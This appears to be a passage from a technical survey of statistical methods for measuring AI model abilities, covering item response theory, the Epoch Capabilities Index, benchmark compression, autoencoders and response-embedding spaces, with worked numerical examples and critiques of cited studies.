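The main benefit of item response models is that they can compare AI models that answered different questions. Suppose model C passes 80% of a set of questions with difficulty −1, and model D passes 50% of a set with difficulty 1. Under the Rasch model, ability is the difficulty plus the logit of the score, so C's ability is −1 + 1.39 = 0.39 and D's is 1 + 0 = 1. D is stronger despite its lower score. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) criticises the common practice of averaging scores over a subset of a benchmark because the average mixes the model's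 ability with the difficulty of the chosen questions. This comparison works only if both sets of difficulties are on the same scale, which usually requires some models to have answered questions from both sets.

It is harder to establish whether a difference of one unit means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Let p(i, j) be the chance that model i passes question j. Under the Rasch model, if p(1, 2) ≥ p(2, 1) and p(2, 3) ≥ p(3, 2), then p(1, 3) ≥ p(3, 1). This follows from writing each comparison in terms of θ − b and adding the first two. The rule is called *double cancellation*. Psychologists can hardly test it, but AI evaluators can, because they can estimate each p by repeating the question. The two-parameter model generally breaks the rule because the same gap in ability changes the log-odds more on a question with higher discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that the two-parameter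 model's equal units come from the assumed curve and not from the data. Even a scale that passes the test may measure the wrong thing, such as how much of a benchmark a model has memorised.

### Estimating abilities and questions together

The worked example treated the discriminations and difficulties as known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from the same table as the abilities. The usual method is *marginal maximum likelihood*, which treats the abilities as random draws from a population with distribution f, normally a bell curve. The probability of the whole table is then

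L = ∏ᵢ ∫ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^(yᵢⱼ) (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − yᵢⱼ) f(θ) dθ

For each model i, the integral averages the probability of its answers over all the abilities it might have. The analyst chooses the question parameters that maximize L, then estimates each model's ability.

As a rough approximation of the integral, suppose ability can only be −1, 0 or 1, with population shares of 25%, 50% and 25%. Model A's answers in the worked example have probabilities of 0.008, 0.063 and 0.056 at these levels. Multiplying each probability by its share and adding the products gives A's contribution to L, about 0.047. Dividing each product by that total gives A a 4% chance of being at −1, 66% at 0 and 30% at 1. The average is 0.26, closer to the population mean than the earlier estimate of 0.42. The computer refits the question curves using these chances as weights, recalculates the chances, and repeats both steps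 until the values settle.

This method is hard to apply to AI data because it was designed for human exams, which have many more people than questions. For the matrix of 48 models by 12,257 MMLU-Pro questions, the two-parameter model has 24,514 question parameters, and each question's two parameters are estimated from only 48 right-or-wrong answers. If all 48 models answer a question correctly, its estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity. Splitting the models into groups leaves even fewer answers per question. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. It used simpler checks to compare the developers because it could not establish that such small groups were adequate for estimating separate question parameters.

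The assumption that abilities follow a bell curve is also doubtful, because AI models come in families of near-copies whose abilities tend to cluster. A wrong ability distribution f can distort the estimates of both the response curves and the abilities.

*Joint* estimation instead treats each ability as an unknown number and assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. It can give biased results when each model answers few questions, but Chen and colleagues note that the two approaches converge when there are many models and many questions. The list of estimated abilities is already a simple encoder. Joint estimation closely resembles the methods that streaming services use to predict film ratings from a mostly empty table of viewers and films. But a streaming service needs only accurate predictions, while an evaluator also wants to interpret the latent values.

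### A general trait without a bell curve

In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply joint estimation to the results of 4,272 language models on 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The questions cover 56 subjects, and models' raw scores on pairs of subjects correlate at between 0.489 and 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

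Xie and colleagues give each model a separate ability in every subject and fit a two-parameter curve to each question. They rescale the abilities in each subject to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the models, but otherwise leave their distribution free. Each subject then has a list of 4,272 abilities, one per model, which they treat as a direction in 4,272-dimensional space. The general trait is the direction closest on average to the 56 subject directions. They measure the distance between two directions by the sine of the angle between them, which equals √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 0.8, for example, gives a distance of 0.6.

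The fitting procedure also penalises each subject's distance from the general trait, to steady the estimates for subjects with few questions. Xie and colleagues choose the size of the penalty by checking predictions on answers left out of the fit. The resulting median distance is 0.106, equivalent to a correlation of 0.994. Because the penalty pulls the subjects together, this is not independent evidence for a general ability. Removing noise from the raw scores would also raise the correlations, and the median does not show how much of the increase comes from the penalty and how much from removing noise.

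The subjects that stay far away despite the penalty are more informative. College mathematics has a distance of 0.749, and its ranking of the models has a correlation of only 0.442 with the general trait's ranking. Abstract algebra, "global facts" and "moral scenarios" are also distant. The definition would produce a general trait from almost any set of positively related subjects, so it does not address Thomson's objection that a general factor can arise from many separate abilities.

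The procedure assigned a discrimination of zero to 2,589 questions (19.6% of the total), so they have no influence on the abilities. These questions correlate negatively with the general trait on average (−0.189), but the procedure does not allow negative discriminations. The models answer 17.1% of them correctly on average, compared with 64.5% of the rest and the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Difficulty alone would not explain accuracy below chance, so many of these questions probably contain a tempting wrong answer or have a wrong answer key.

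Ranking models by the general trait gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average score. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.958 and share 19 of their top 20 models. Seventeen of the 20 highest-ranked models come from one series of fine-tuned models, and leaderboard users had already questioned that series' results. Xie and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that test questions had leaked into training. An item response model scores a memorised answer the same as a correct solution.

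Forcing all subjects to share one ability has a larger effect. Under that restriction, 271 models fall by more than 1,000 places, and many of them do well on moral scenarios, professional law or elementary mathematics.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the underlying model:

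score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models have no uncertainty because their values are set in advance, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between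 0.1 and 0.9.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, the slope is 0.21 and the same improvement takes only about 13 points.

A shallow slope means something different for a whole benchmark than for a single question. Imagine a benchmark in which half the questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, all with a discrimination of 1. At ability 0, the probability of a correct answer to each question rises by 0.105 per unit of ability, so the benchmark's average score rises at the same rate. For a single question with difficulty 0 and the same discrimination, the rate would be 0.25. The benchmark looks less discriminating only because its questions vary in difficulty. Whole-benchmark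 scores also hide faulty or unusual questions that an analysis of single answers can expose.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, both rises change the log-odds of the expected score by the same amount, but this is because the model uses a logistic curve. An analyst could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curves to match and fit the scores equally well. Claims that progress has sped up therefore depend partly on the choice of curve if they are based on the shape of the index's trend.

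Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, but defend assuming one as the simplest starting point. The resulting errors resemble the Claudiness component. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. The index still closely tracks models' *time horizons*, an outside measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. In their comparison, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Both measures rise with release date, which may account for some of this agreement.

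A 2026 Bayesian extension of the index gives each test-taker four abilities: "fluid intelligence", "scientific knowledge and reasoning", "agentic capabilities" and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The test-takers include AI models and groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, whereas many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ability cannot reproduce both patterns.

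Only 6% of the extended table is filled in, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers then assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, although four runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic ability. The four-ability version predicts held-out scores much better than the single index does, which is good evidence that a single number loses information. The evidence for these four abilities is weaker, because the runs agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions. The benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy QA ability have no results from models newer than mid-2024, so recent models' positions on it come from the assumptions.

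### Safety and reasoning in the same benchmark

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies the multidimensional model to single questions. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted it to the results of 100 models with publicly available weights on 16 benchmarks, which contain more than 34,000 questions in total. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. Without using this grouping, the method produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named "general reasoning" and "safety".

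The following table gives the correlations of five benchmark scores with the two dimensions.

| Benchmark | Intended target | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The negative values for HarmBench are not a problem, because in this fit a low value on the safety dimension goes with safe behaviour.

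Models' scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, differ almost entirely according to reasoning ability. One question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires keeping track of who is who, so a model that reasons poorly can fail it without being biased about age. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and treats failure to supply that knowledge as safe. Better reasoners therefore get lower safety scores.

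Some benchmarks mix the two dimensions. HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests align with safety, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, lean towards reasoning. The 250 harmless prompts among WildJailbreak's 2,250, which test whether a model refuses too readily, also lean towards reasoning. Averaging over all of a benchmark's questions hides these differences.

Ai2 got the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis, which shows that the fitting procedure is stable on these data. But a battery of six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks was likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and Ai2 warns that other benchmarks could yield other dimensions. The finding that BBQ groups with the reasoning tests is stronger evidence, because it contradicts Ai2's grouping of the benchmarks. Still, this finding concerns differences between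 models. If all 100 models shared the same bias, BBQ might detect it in each of them, but the correlations would not show it.

The fitted item response model correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes an AI model does about as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. The plain average was slightly better than the fitted model at ranking AI models by their performance on randomly held-out questions.

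### Short and adaptive tests

An evaluator can also use item response models to decide which questions to leave out. A question provides *information* of a²P(1 − P) about the tested model's ability, which is greatest when that model has an even chance of passing. With a = 2, the information is 1 if the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, but only 0.07 if the model is two units stronger and will almost certainly pass. About fourteen questions that easy provide as much information as one whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

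tinyBenchmarks and metabench are short tests made of a small, fixed set of questions from much larger benchmarks. Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* instead adapts the test to each model. It estimates the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks from public leaderboard results, then repeatedly chooses questions suited to its current estimate of the model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* report that adaptive tests also work on safety benchmarks. None of these methods can choose a new question this way until some models have answered it, because they estimate its difficulty from those answers.

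Recovering a benchmark's total score from a few questions shows that the other questions are redundant, but not that the benchmark is valid. If a benchmark consisted of one question copied a thousand times, a single copy would recover the total perfectly, whatever the question measured.

Selecting questions by their discrimination can reduce validity. The questions with the highest discrimination tend to resemble most of the others in the battery, so the short test may drop every question on a rare but important skill and still predict the total score very well. Ai2 also warns that someone could deliberately use BenchMIRT's estimates to find and remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass.

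## Learned encoders of model behaviour

Joint estimation of an item response model already gives each AI model a list of latent values. Learned encoders produce such lists using neural network training methods, which let an analyst add information that a table of passes and fails lacks, such as the wording of the questions, and use response curves more complicated than the logistic one. The simplest learned encoders are mathematically equivalent to the older methods.

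### Where old and new methods coincide

In an autoencoder, the encoder turns a model's p test results, x, into k numbers, z, and a *decoder* turns z back into an estimate of x. Training adjusts both functions to bring the estimate as close as possible to x.

Suppose that both functions are linear, so that z = Wx and the estimate is Vz. Suppose also that each test has mean 0 across models and that training minimises the total squared error

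Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − VWxᵢ‖²

All the estimates lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of V. The closest point to x in that subspace is its perpendicular projection, and setting W = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ gives this projection for every model. By Pythagoras, the squared length of x is the squared length of the projection plus the squared error, so the error is smallest for the subspace that retains the most variance. The first k principal components span that subspace. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that every local minimum of this error is also a global one, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior minimum.

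A linear autoencoder thus gives the same reconstructions as PCA, but not necessarily the same axes. For any invertible k × k matrix A, the analyst can replace W with AW and V with VA⁻¹ without changing any estimate. PCA also requires its axes to be uncorrelated and ordered by variance, but a plain autoencoder does not. One training run might therefore produce an axis for skill, while another run produces an axis that combines skill and refusal.

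For pass/fail results, a one-layer decoder with an S-shaped output gives

P = σ(aⱼ·zᵢ + dⱼ)

as the chance that model i passes item j. In a neural network, aⱼ holds the weights and dⱼ is the bias. In the multidimensional item response model, the same symbols are the discriminations and the easiness of the item. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is

−Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed answers, so training the network is maximum likelihood estimation. If the encoder is a table with one adjustable vector per AI model, the procedure is joint estimation.

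The methods therefore range in flexibility from straight lines, to a fixed S-shaped curve, to decoders with several layers. More flexible decoders can reproduce curved relationships with fewer dimensions, but they make a model's position harder to interpret, partly because quite different arrangements of the models can fit equally well.

### Tables trained to predict correct answers

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, trained an early encoder of this kind on the answers of 112 openly available language models to 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks. The inputs are a model's index number and a question's text. The index selects a row of the table, which holds the model's vector m. A ready-made text-embedding network turns the question into 768 numbers, and a trained layer converts these into a vector q of the same length as m. The decoder multiplies the two vectors entry by entry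 and applies a linear classifier, so that

P = σ(w₁m₁q₁ + … + w_Km_Kq_K + c)

Absorbing each w into q gives the multidimensional item response model, except that the discriminations come from the question's text. The constant c is the same for all questions, so there is no separate difficulty parameter. A hard question must therefore have a vector whose product with almost every model's vector is low, so part of the latent space is used to represent difficulty.

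EmbedLLM predicted 74.1% of results on new questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for a method that looks up the most similar training questions. On average, models of similar size or with a shared speciality, such as coding, had vectors closer together than other models did.

Zhuang and colleagues then retrained the table with individual benchmarks left out. Including MMLU improved predictions of scores on the other benchmarks, but including other benchmarks worsened predictions for GPQA. They conclude that the vectors capture properties of the embedder's training data as well as of the models. The same model would therefore get different coordinates if the embedder were trained on different benchmarks. About 14,000 of the questions come from MMLU, so the distance between two models depends heavily on how they differ on that benchmark.

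Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, used the same 112 models and ten benchmarks but gave difficulty its own place in the geometry:

P = σ(m·q/‖q‖ − ‖q‖)

The first term, the length of the model vector's projection onto the question's direction, serves as the model's ability on that question. The second term, the length of the question's vector, serves as the question's difficulty. Suppose model A has the vector (3, 1) and model B has (1, 3). On a question with the vector (2, 0), A's projection is 3, B's is 1 and the difficulty is 2, so A has a 73% chance of passing and B has 27%. On a question with the vector (0, 2), the chances are reversed. Which model does better depends on the question's direction, and neither is better overall.

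Yao and colleagues point out that this is a multidimensional item response model in which every question's discriminations form a vector of length 1. The restriction separates difficulty from direction, but it assumes that all questions distinguish equally sharply between models along their own directions.

JE-IRT adds a trained mapping from a question's text to its vector, using a fixed text encoder and a two-layer network, so it can place a question that no model has answered. Predictions also change smoothly across the space. If two question vectors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − ε, a model's predicted chances of answering the two questions correctly differ by at most ¼√(2ε)‖m‖, where m is the model's vector. With a cosine of 0.98 and a model vector of length 3, the limit is 15 percentage points. However, this limit depends on how close the questions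 are in the trained space, and similarly worded questions may not be close together there.

To add a new AI model, the analyst keeps the question vectors fixed and estimates only the new model's vector, using ordinary logistic regression. In a test with ten held-out models, estimating the vectors from a tenth of the usual training answers gave accuracy within half a percentage point of that from training on all models together.

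Vector length tracks question difficulty, and models' average accuracy falls almost steadily as length increases. Length alone separates wrong answers from right ones with an *AUC* of 0.73 to 0.77. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer belongs to a question with a longer vector than a randomly chosen right answer does, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

However, a question's direction reflects more than its topic. A length cannot be negative, so a question that nearly every model passes needs a direction in which nearly every model has a large projection. Questions from ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, also form an isolated group, although other benchmarks in the battery cover maths. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the models' average accuracy on ASDiv, which is only about 4%. Such a low score on fairly simple problems may come from a scoring fault, in which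 case the direction of these questions would reflect that fault.

Some directions match a recognisable skill. Yao and colleagues averaged the vectors of questions from three maths subjects in MMLU, subtracted the average of the rest and used the difference as an "arithmetic" direction. One question far along this direction came from the virology section and required calculating the prevalence of a disease. With the original text embeddings, the same procedure often selected questions that merely contained numbers.

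The number of dimensions is less informative. Yao and colleagues calculated the *effective rank* of the model vectors, which is e raised to the entropy of the components' shares of variance. Two components with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. They interpret their high values as a sign that models' abilities are not easy to compress. But the effective rank kept rising as they made the vectors longer, so it partly reflects their choice of length. Training usually starts from random vectors, and directions that barely affect the predictions may keep their initial random variation.

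### Does a single ability fail on AI data?

Yao and colleagues motivate their geometry with evidence that the ordinary two-parameter model fits AI data badly. They fitted it to 3,000 test questions without requiring positive discriminations. Many questions had negative discriminations, meaning that stronger models were less likely to pass them, and many others had values near zero. The fitted model predicted that all or nearly all AI models would get the same result on 42.5% of the questions, but only 2.7% of questions had unanimous results. Models with higher overall accuracy also regularly failed questions that weaker models passed.

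Even if a single ability explained all performance, a stronger model would fail some questions that a weaker one passes. If the stronger model has an 80% chance of passing each question and the weaker has a 70% chance, the stronger will fail about a fifth of the questions the weaker passes. Only a theory with no element of chance predicts that the stronger model will pass all of them.

The 42.5% figure has a similar problem. If 30% of models pass a question regardless of ability, the correct curve is flat at 0.3. Failure is then the more likely result for every model, so even a perfect fit would predict that they all fail. If the fitted probabilities were close to 0 for all models, the fitting procedure is more likely to be at fault, because the flat curve would have fitted the answers better.

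Negative discriminations are harder to dismiss as evidence of several abilities, but faulty questions can also cause them, and with only 112 models, some questions that discriminate weakly will get negative estimates by chance. JE-IRT's results on held-out questions are better evidence, because accuracy rises as the vectors gain dimensions, up to about 256. But the added dimensions also give the network more capacity to estimate difficulty from a question's wording.

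### Neural item response models

Another group of encoders keeps the parameters of item response theory and uses neural networks to estimate them. PSN-IRT, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, has one network for AI models and one for questions. The first outputs a single ability θ. The second outputs four parameters for

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

This is the earlier three-parameter model with an added upper limit, d, on the chance that even a very strong model passes. A question with a wrong answer key might have a low d.

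Each network's input is a *one-hot* code, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the model or question. The code contains no information except identity, so a network of any depth is equivalent to a lookup table with one output per code. PSN-IRT can therefore represent only what the ordinary four-parameter model can, and any difference in accuracy must come from how training finds the parameters.

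That difference is large. Zhou and colleagues compared several methods using the results of 12 models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. In the table below, VIBO is a variational method of the kind described in the next part, and Deep-IRT is an earlier neural method.

| Method | Held-out answers predicted correctly | AUC | Kendall's τ between two halves of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 72.1% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
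| VIBO | 71.9% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Deep-IRT | 79.7% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| PSN-IRT | 80.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Each question has at most 12 answers from which to estimate four parameters, so the standard estimates are bound to be noisy. All questions share the later layers of PSN-IRT's network, which probably pulls the questions' parameters towards common values, much as a good prior would.

The last column compares rankings of the 12 models from two halves of the test data. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.97 means that the two rankings order one pair differently. PSN-IRT's advantage in stability over most of the other methods is therefore a difference of only one pair.

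Zhou and colleagues also replaced the question codes with text embeddings, and accuracy fell to 78.1%. This is consistent with JE-IRT's use of text, because PSN-IRT fills in missing answers to questions that other models have already answered, so the wording adds little information. However, PSN-IRT has to be retrained before it can analyse a new question.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates far more abilities, 35 for mathematics alone. A language model filled in a Q-matrix, which records the abilities each question requires, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, and experts checked a 10% sample. The encoder is a table that gives each of 41 AI models 35 values between 0 and 1, one for each ability. For each question, the decoder subtracts a difficulty from each ability value, multiplies the differences by the question's discrimination, and sets the result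 to zero for abilities the question does not require. It then passes these 35 numbers through several layers. This decoder design, called NeuralCD, comes from educational testing.

If the weights in these layers were unrestricted, a higher algebra value could raise the predicted chance of passing one question and lower it on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow no negative weights. Raising the value on any dimension then raises each unit in every layer or leaves it unchanged, so it can never lower the predicted chance of passing a question. This gives each dimension a fixed direction from worse to better.

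This *monotonicity constraint* makes a dimension interpretable but doesn't show that its name, which comes from the Q-matrix, is correct. As one test of validity, Zhang and colleagues correlate each ability with accuracy on the questions assigned to it. For 18 abilities, the correlation is above 0.7 on at least two of three maths benchmarks. But the ability estimates come from the answers to those same questions, so this mostly confirms that the network fits its data.

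Comparing estimates from different benchmarks is more informative. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions, 14 have estimates that correlate above 0.5 in all three pairs of benchmarks. A general factor could still produce these correlations, since a strong model tends to score well on everything. For the abilities to count as separate, "geometry" on one benchmark should correlate more strongly with "geometry" on another than with "algebra".

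Their encoder also predicts results on unseen questions, with an average AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a single-ability baseline. The baseline could not have scored higher, because Zhang and colleagues gave all unseen questions the same default difficulty, so it predicts the same chance of a correct answer for every question a given model faces.

### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder gives each AI model a point. A *variational autoencoder*, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, gives it a probability distribution q(z) over possible positions, usually a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation on each dimension. Training maximises

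E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log-probability of the model's results x, averaged over the positions in q. The second is a penalty, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far q departs from the *prior* p(z), the distribution of positions that the analyst assumes before seeing any results. The prior is normally a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

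Model A from the item response example shows how the two terms interact. As before, suppose ability can only be −1, 0 or 1, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

| Distribution q over −1, 0 and 1 | Average log-probability | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | −3.33 | 0 | −3.33 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | −2.77 | 0.69 | −3.47 |
| 4%, 66%, 30% | −2.89 | 0.16 | −3.05 |

In the first row, q does not depend on A's answers and there is no penalty. In the second, q puts all its probability on the ability that fits best, and the penalty is larger than the gain in fit. In the third, q uses the probabilities calculated earlier for A's ability, and no other distribution gives a higher objective. This objective, −3.05, is the log of 0.047, A's contribution to the marginal likelihood. In general, the objective never exceeds the log of the marginal likelihood and equals it when q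 is exactly right. Training a variational autoencoder with a one-layer logistic decoder therefore approximates fitting the multidimensional item response model by marginal maximum likelihood.

The main addition is a trained encoder network that computes a model's distribution directly from its row of results, even if the model is new, whereas older methods find each model's distribution with a separate calculation. The encoder needs many rows to train on. For the matrix of 48 models by 12,257 MMLU-Pro questions, a first layer of only 64 units would have 784,448 weights.

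For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the penalty on each dimension is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero at μ = 0 and s = 1, 0.32 at μ = 0 and s = 0.5, and 2.32 at μ = 2 and s = 0.5. It applies to precise positions as well as unusual ones. The prior fixes the centre and unit of the scale and makes the estimated positions of models with few results more stable. Assuming a normal distribution can distort the estimates when the models form clusters, as it can in marginal maximum likelihood.

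The penalty can also cause *posterior collapse*, which leaves whole dimensions unused. If a dimension improves the fit by less than its penalty, the best solution is to give every model the prior on that dimension, with μ = 0 and s = 1, and the decoder then ignores the dimension.

For linear decoders, an exact rule follows from Tipping and Bishop's 1999 work on probabilistic PCA. If the decoder's noise variance is fixed at v for every test, the best solution keeps the principal components with eigenvalues above v, up to the chosen number of dimensions, and collapses the rest. With standardised tests and v = 1, this is Kaiser's rule. In the earlier example of an easy, a medium and a hard test, the false second dimension had an eigenvalue of 0.56, so a variational autoencoder would drop it at v = 1 but keep it at v = 0.5. Many analysts multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, which changes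 the solution in the same way as multiplying v by that factor. The number of surviving dimensions is therefore no more objective than a retention rule in factor analysis, and a real skill that only one test requires can disappear.

Useful dimensions can also collapse during training. At first the encoder's output is close to random, so the decoder's weights on it may shrink towards zero, which leaves the encoder with no signal to learn from. A common remedy is to start the penalty at zero and increase it gradually. Analysts should repeat the training before concluding that a collapsed dimension is absent from the data.

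### Spaces built from the text of answers

The encoders so far need someone to mark the answers. The *Data Kernel Perspective Space* needs only their text. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe the procedure, which has six steps:

1. Choose a set of m queries.
2. Put each query to every AI model r times.
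3. Use a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector of p numbers.
4. Average the r vectors for each query, which gives each AI model a table with m rows and p columns.
5. Calculate the distance between every two models by subtracting one table from the other, squaring and adding the entries, taking the square root and rescaling for the number of queries.
6. Use *multidimensional scaling* to find points in a few dimensions whose distances match these as closely as possible.

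If model A is 1 unit from B, B is 1 unit from C, and A is 2 units from C, multidimensional scaling places the three on a line at −1, 0 and 1. Classical scaling squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, and takes the leading eigenvectors of the result. For distances of this type, this is equivalent to PCA on a table with one row per AI model and one column for each combination of query and embedding dimension. Ten queries and a 768-dimensional embedding give 7,680 columns. The novelty is that the columns describe what a model wrote, not whether it was right.

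Helm and colleagues made 550 variants of one Llama 2 model by adding a different statement about the statistician R. A. Fisher to each prompt. Half of the statements concerned his achievements and half his support for eugenics. The first dimension of the learned representation separated the two groups. A variant's nearest neighbours also helped predict how often it would answer "yes" to "Was RA Fisher great?", a question outside the query set. Because the experimenters controlled the only difference between the variants, the separation is unusually direct evidence that a dimension responds to a known cause.

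Positions computed from only a few sampled answers per query are estimates. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that distances in the estimated space approach those in the true space as r, the number of sampled answers per query, grows. If the number of queries also grows, the distances still converge provided that the average variance of the answers, divided by r, goes to zero. The "true" space here is the one that these queries and this embedding model would produce with unlimited sampling. The theorem therefore concerns reliability and does not establish whether the space reflects a property that an evaluator cares about.

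Their version of multidimensional scaling minimises the squared differences between the original and fitted distances. Rotating or shifting a solution doesn't change the fit, and sometimes two unrelated arrangements fit equally well.

*Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) adds an error bound for finite samples. The bound guarantees that the error shrinks as more models are added if the number of answers per query grows faster than the square of the number of models. Helm and colleagues' main experiments used one answer per query for 50 or 58 models, far fewer than this condition calls for. Because a bound of this kind describes a bad case, the models' estimated positions may still be accurate, but the theory does not show that they are.

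The choice of queries matters more in practice. Helm and colleagues trained 50 variants of Llama 2 on questions and answers from a public website, including material on politics and government for 25 of them. Ten queries about politics clearly separated the two groups. A variant's position along the direction that best separated them correlated with its share of political training data (Kendall's τ = 0.42). With ten queries on topics outside the training data, τ was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance. It took about 50 such queries to classify the variants as well as ten political ones did.

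In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) formalise this dependence. They write the squared distance between models f and f′ on query q as

α₁(q)φ₁(f, f′) + … + α_R(q)φ_R(f, f′)

Each φ measures how much the two models differ in one respect, and α measures how strongly the query reveals that difference. If a share ρ of queries have α = 0 for a given respect, then m random queries all miss it with probability ρᵐ. With ρ = 0.9, this is 35% for ten queries and 0.5% for fifty. For two equally common classes of model, the chance that classification in the space can do no better than guessing is at most the sum of ρᵐ over all respects, plus a term that vanishes as the number of labelled models grows.

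The theorem also assumes that the text-embedding model preserves some difference between the classes, which limits its use for capability tests. "The answer is 57" and "The answer is 58" are nearly the same text, so an embedding model may place them close together even though only one is correct. Two models that differ in tone could then be further apart than two that differ in arithmetic.

Averaging also loses information. If one model always gives a neutral answer and another alternates between two opposite answers, their average vectors may be the same. The 2026 framework avoids this by comparing whole distributions of answers. This requires several answers per query, unless the model always gives the same one.

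### Item positions from hidden states

A question's position can also be based on what happens inside the models that answer it. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in RepCore, a method for *benchmark compression*, which means selecting a few questions to stand in for a whole benchmark. RepCore addresses the case where only ten models have taken a new benchmark. Ten pass/fail results can form only 1,024 patterns, so many of the 6,511 questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, must have identical entries in the response matrix.

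RepCore records each model's *hidden state*, the list of internal values in its final layer, at the last token of its answer. Because these lists differ in length and meaning between models, a separate linear layer for each model converts each list to 4,096 numbers, and a network shared by all models reduces these to 32. During training, a linear classifier predicts from the 32 numbers whether the model answered correctly. RepCore then averages each question's 32 numbers over the ten models, groups questions whose averages point in similar directions, and selects the most central question of each group.

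The other models answer only the selected questions. A simple regression estimates their results on the remaining questions from how many of the ten original models passed each one. With 20 questions from the maths benchmark GSM8K, the estimated ranking of models correlated at 0.872 with the ranking on the full benchmark. The correlation was 0.839 for tinyBenchmarks, which uses an item response model, and 0.815 for 20 random questions.

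RepCore's 32 dimensions describe questions, and a newly tested model receives only an estimated score. The method needs access to the internals of the ten original models, although models tested later can be closed. Harding and Sharadin point out that behaviour alone cannot always reveal which capability produced an answer. Hidden states could in principle help with this problem, but RepCore's training rewards anything in the hidden state that predicts a correct answer, which may include signs of length or format as well as reasoning.

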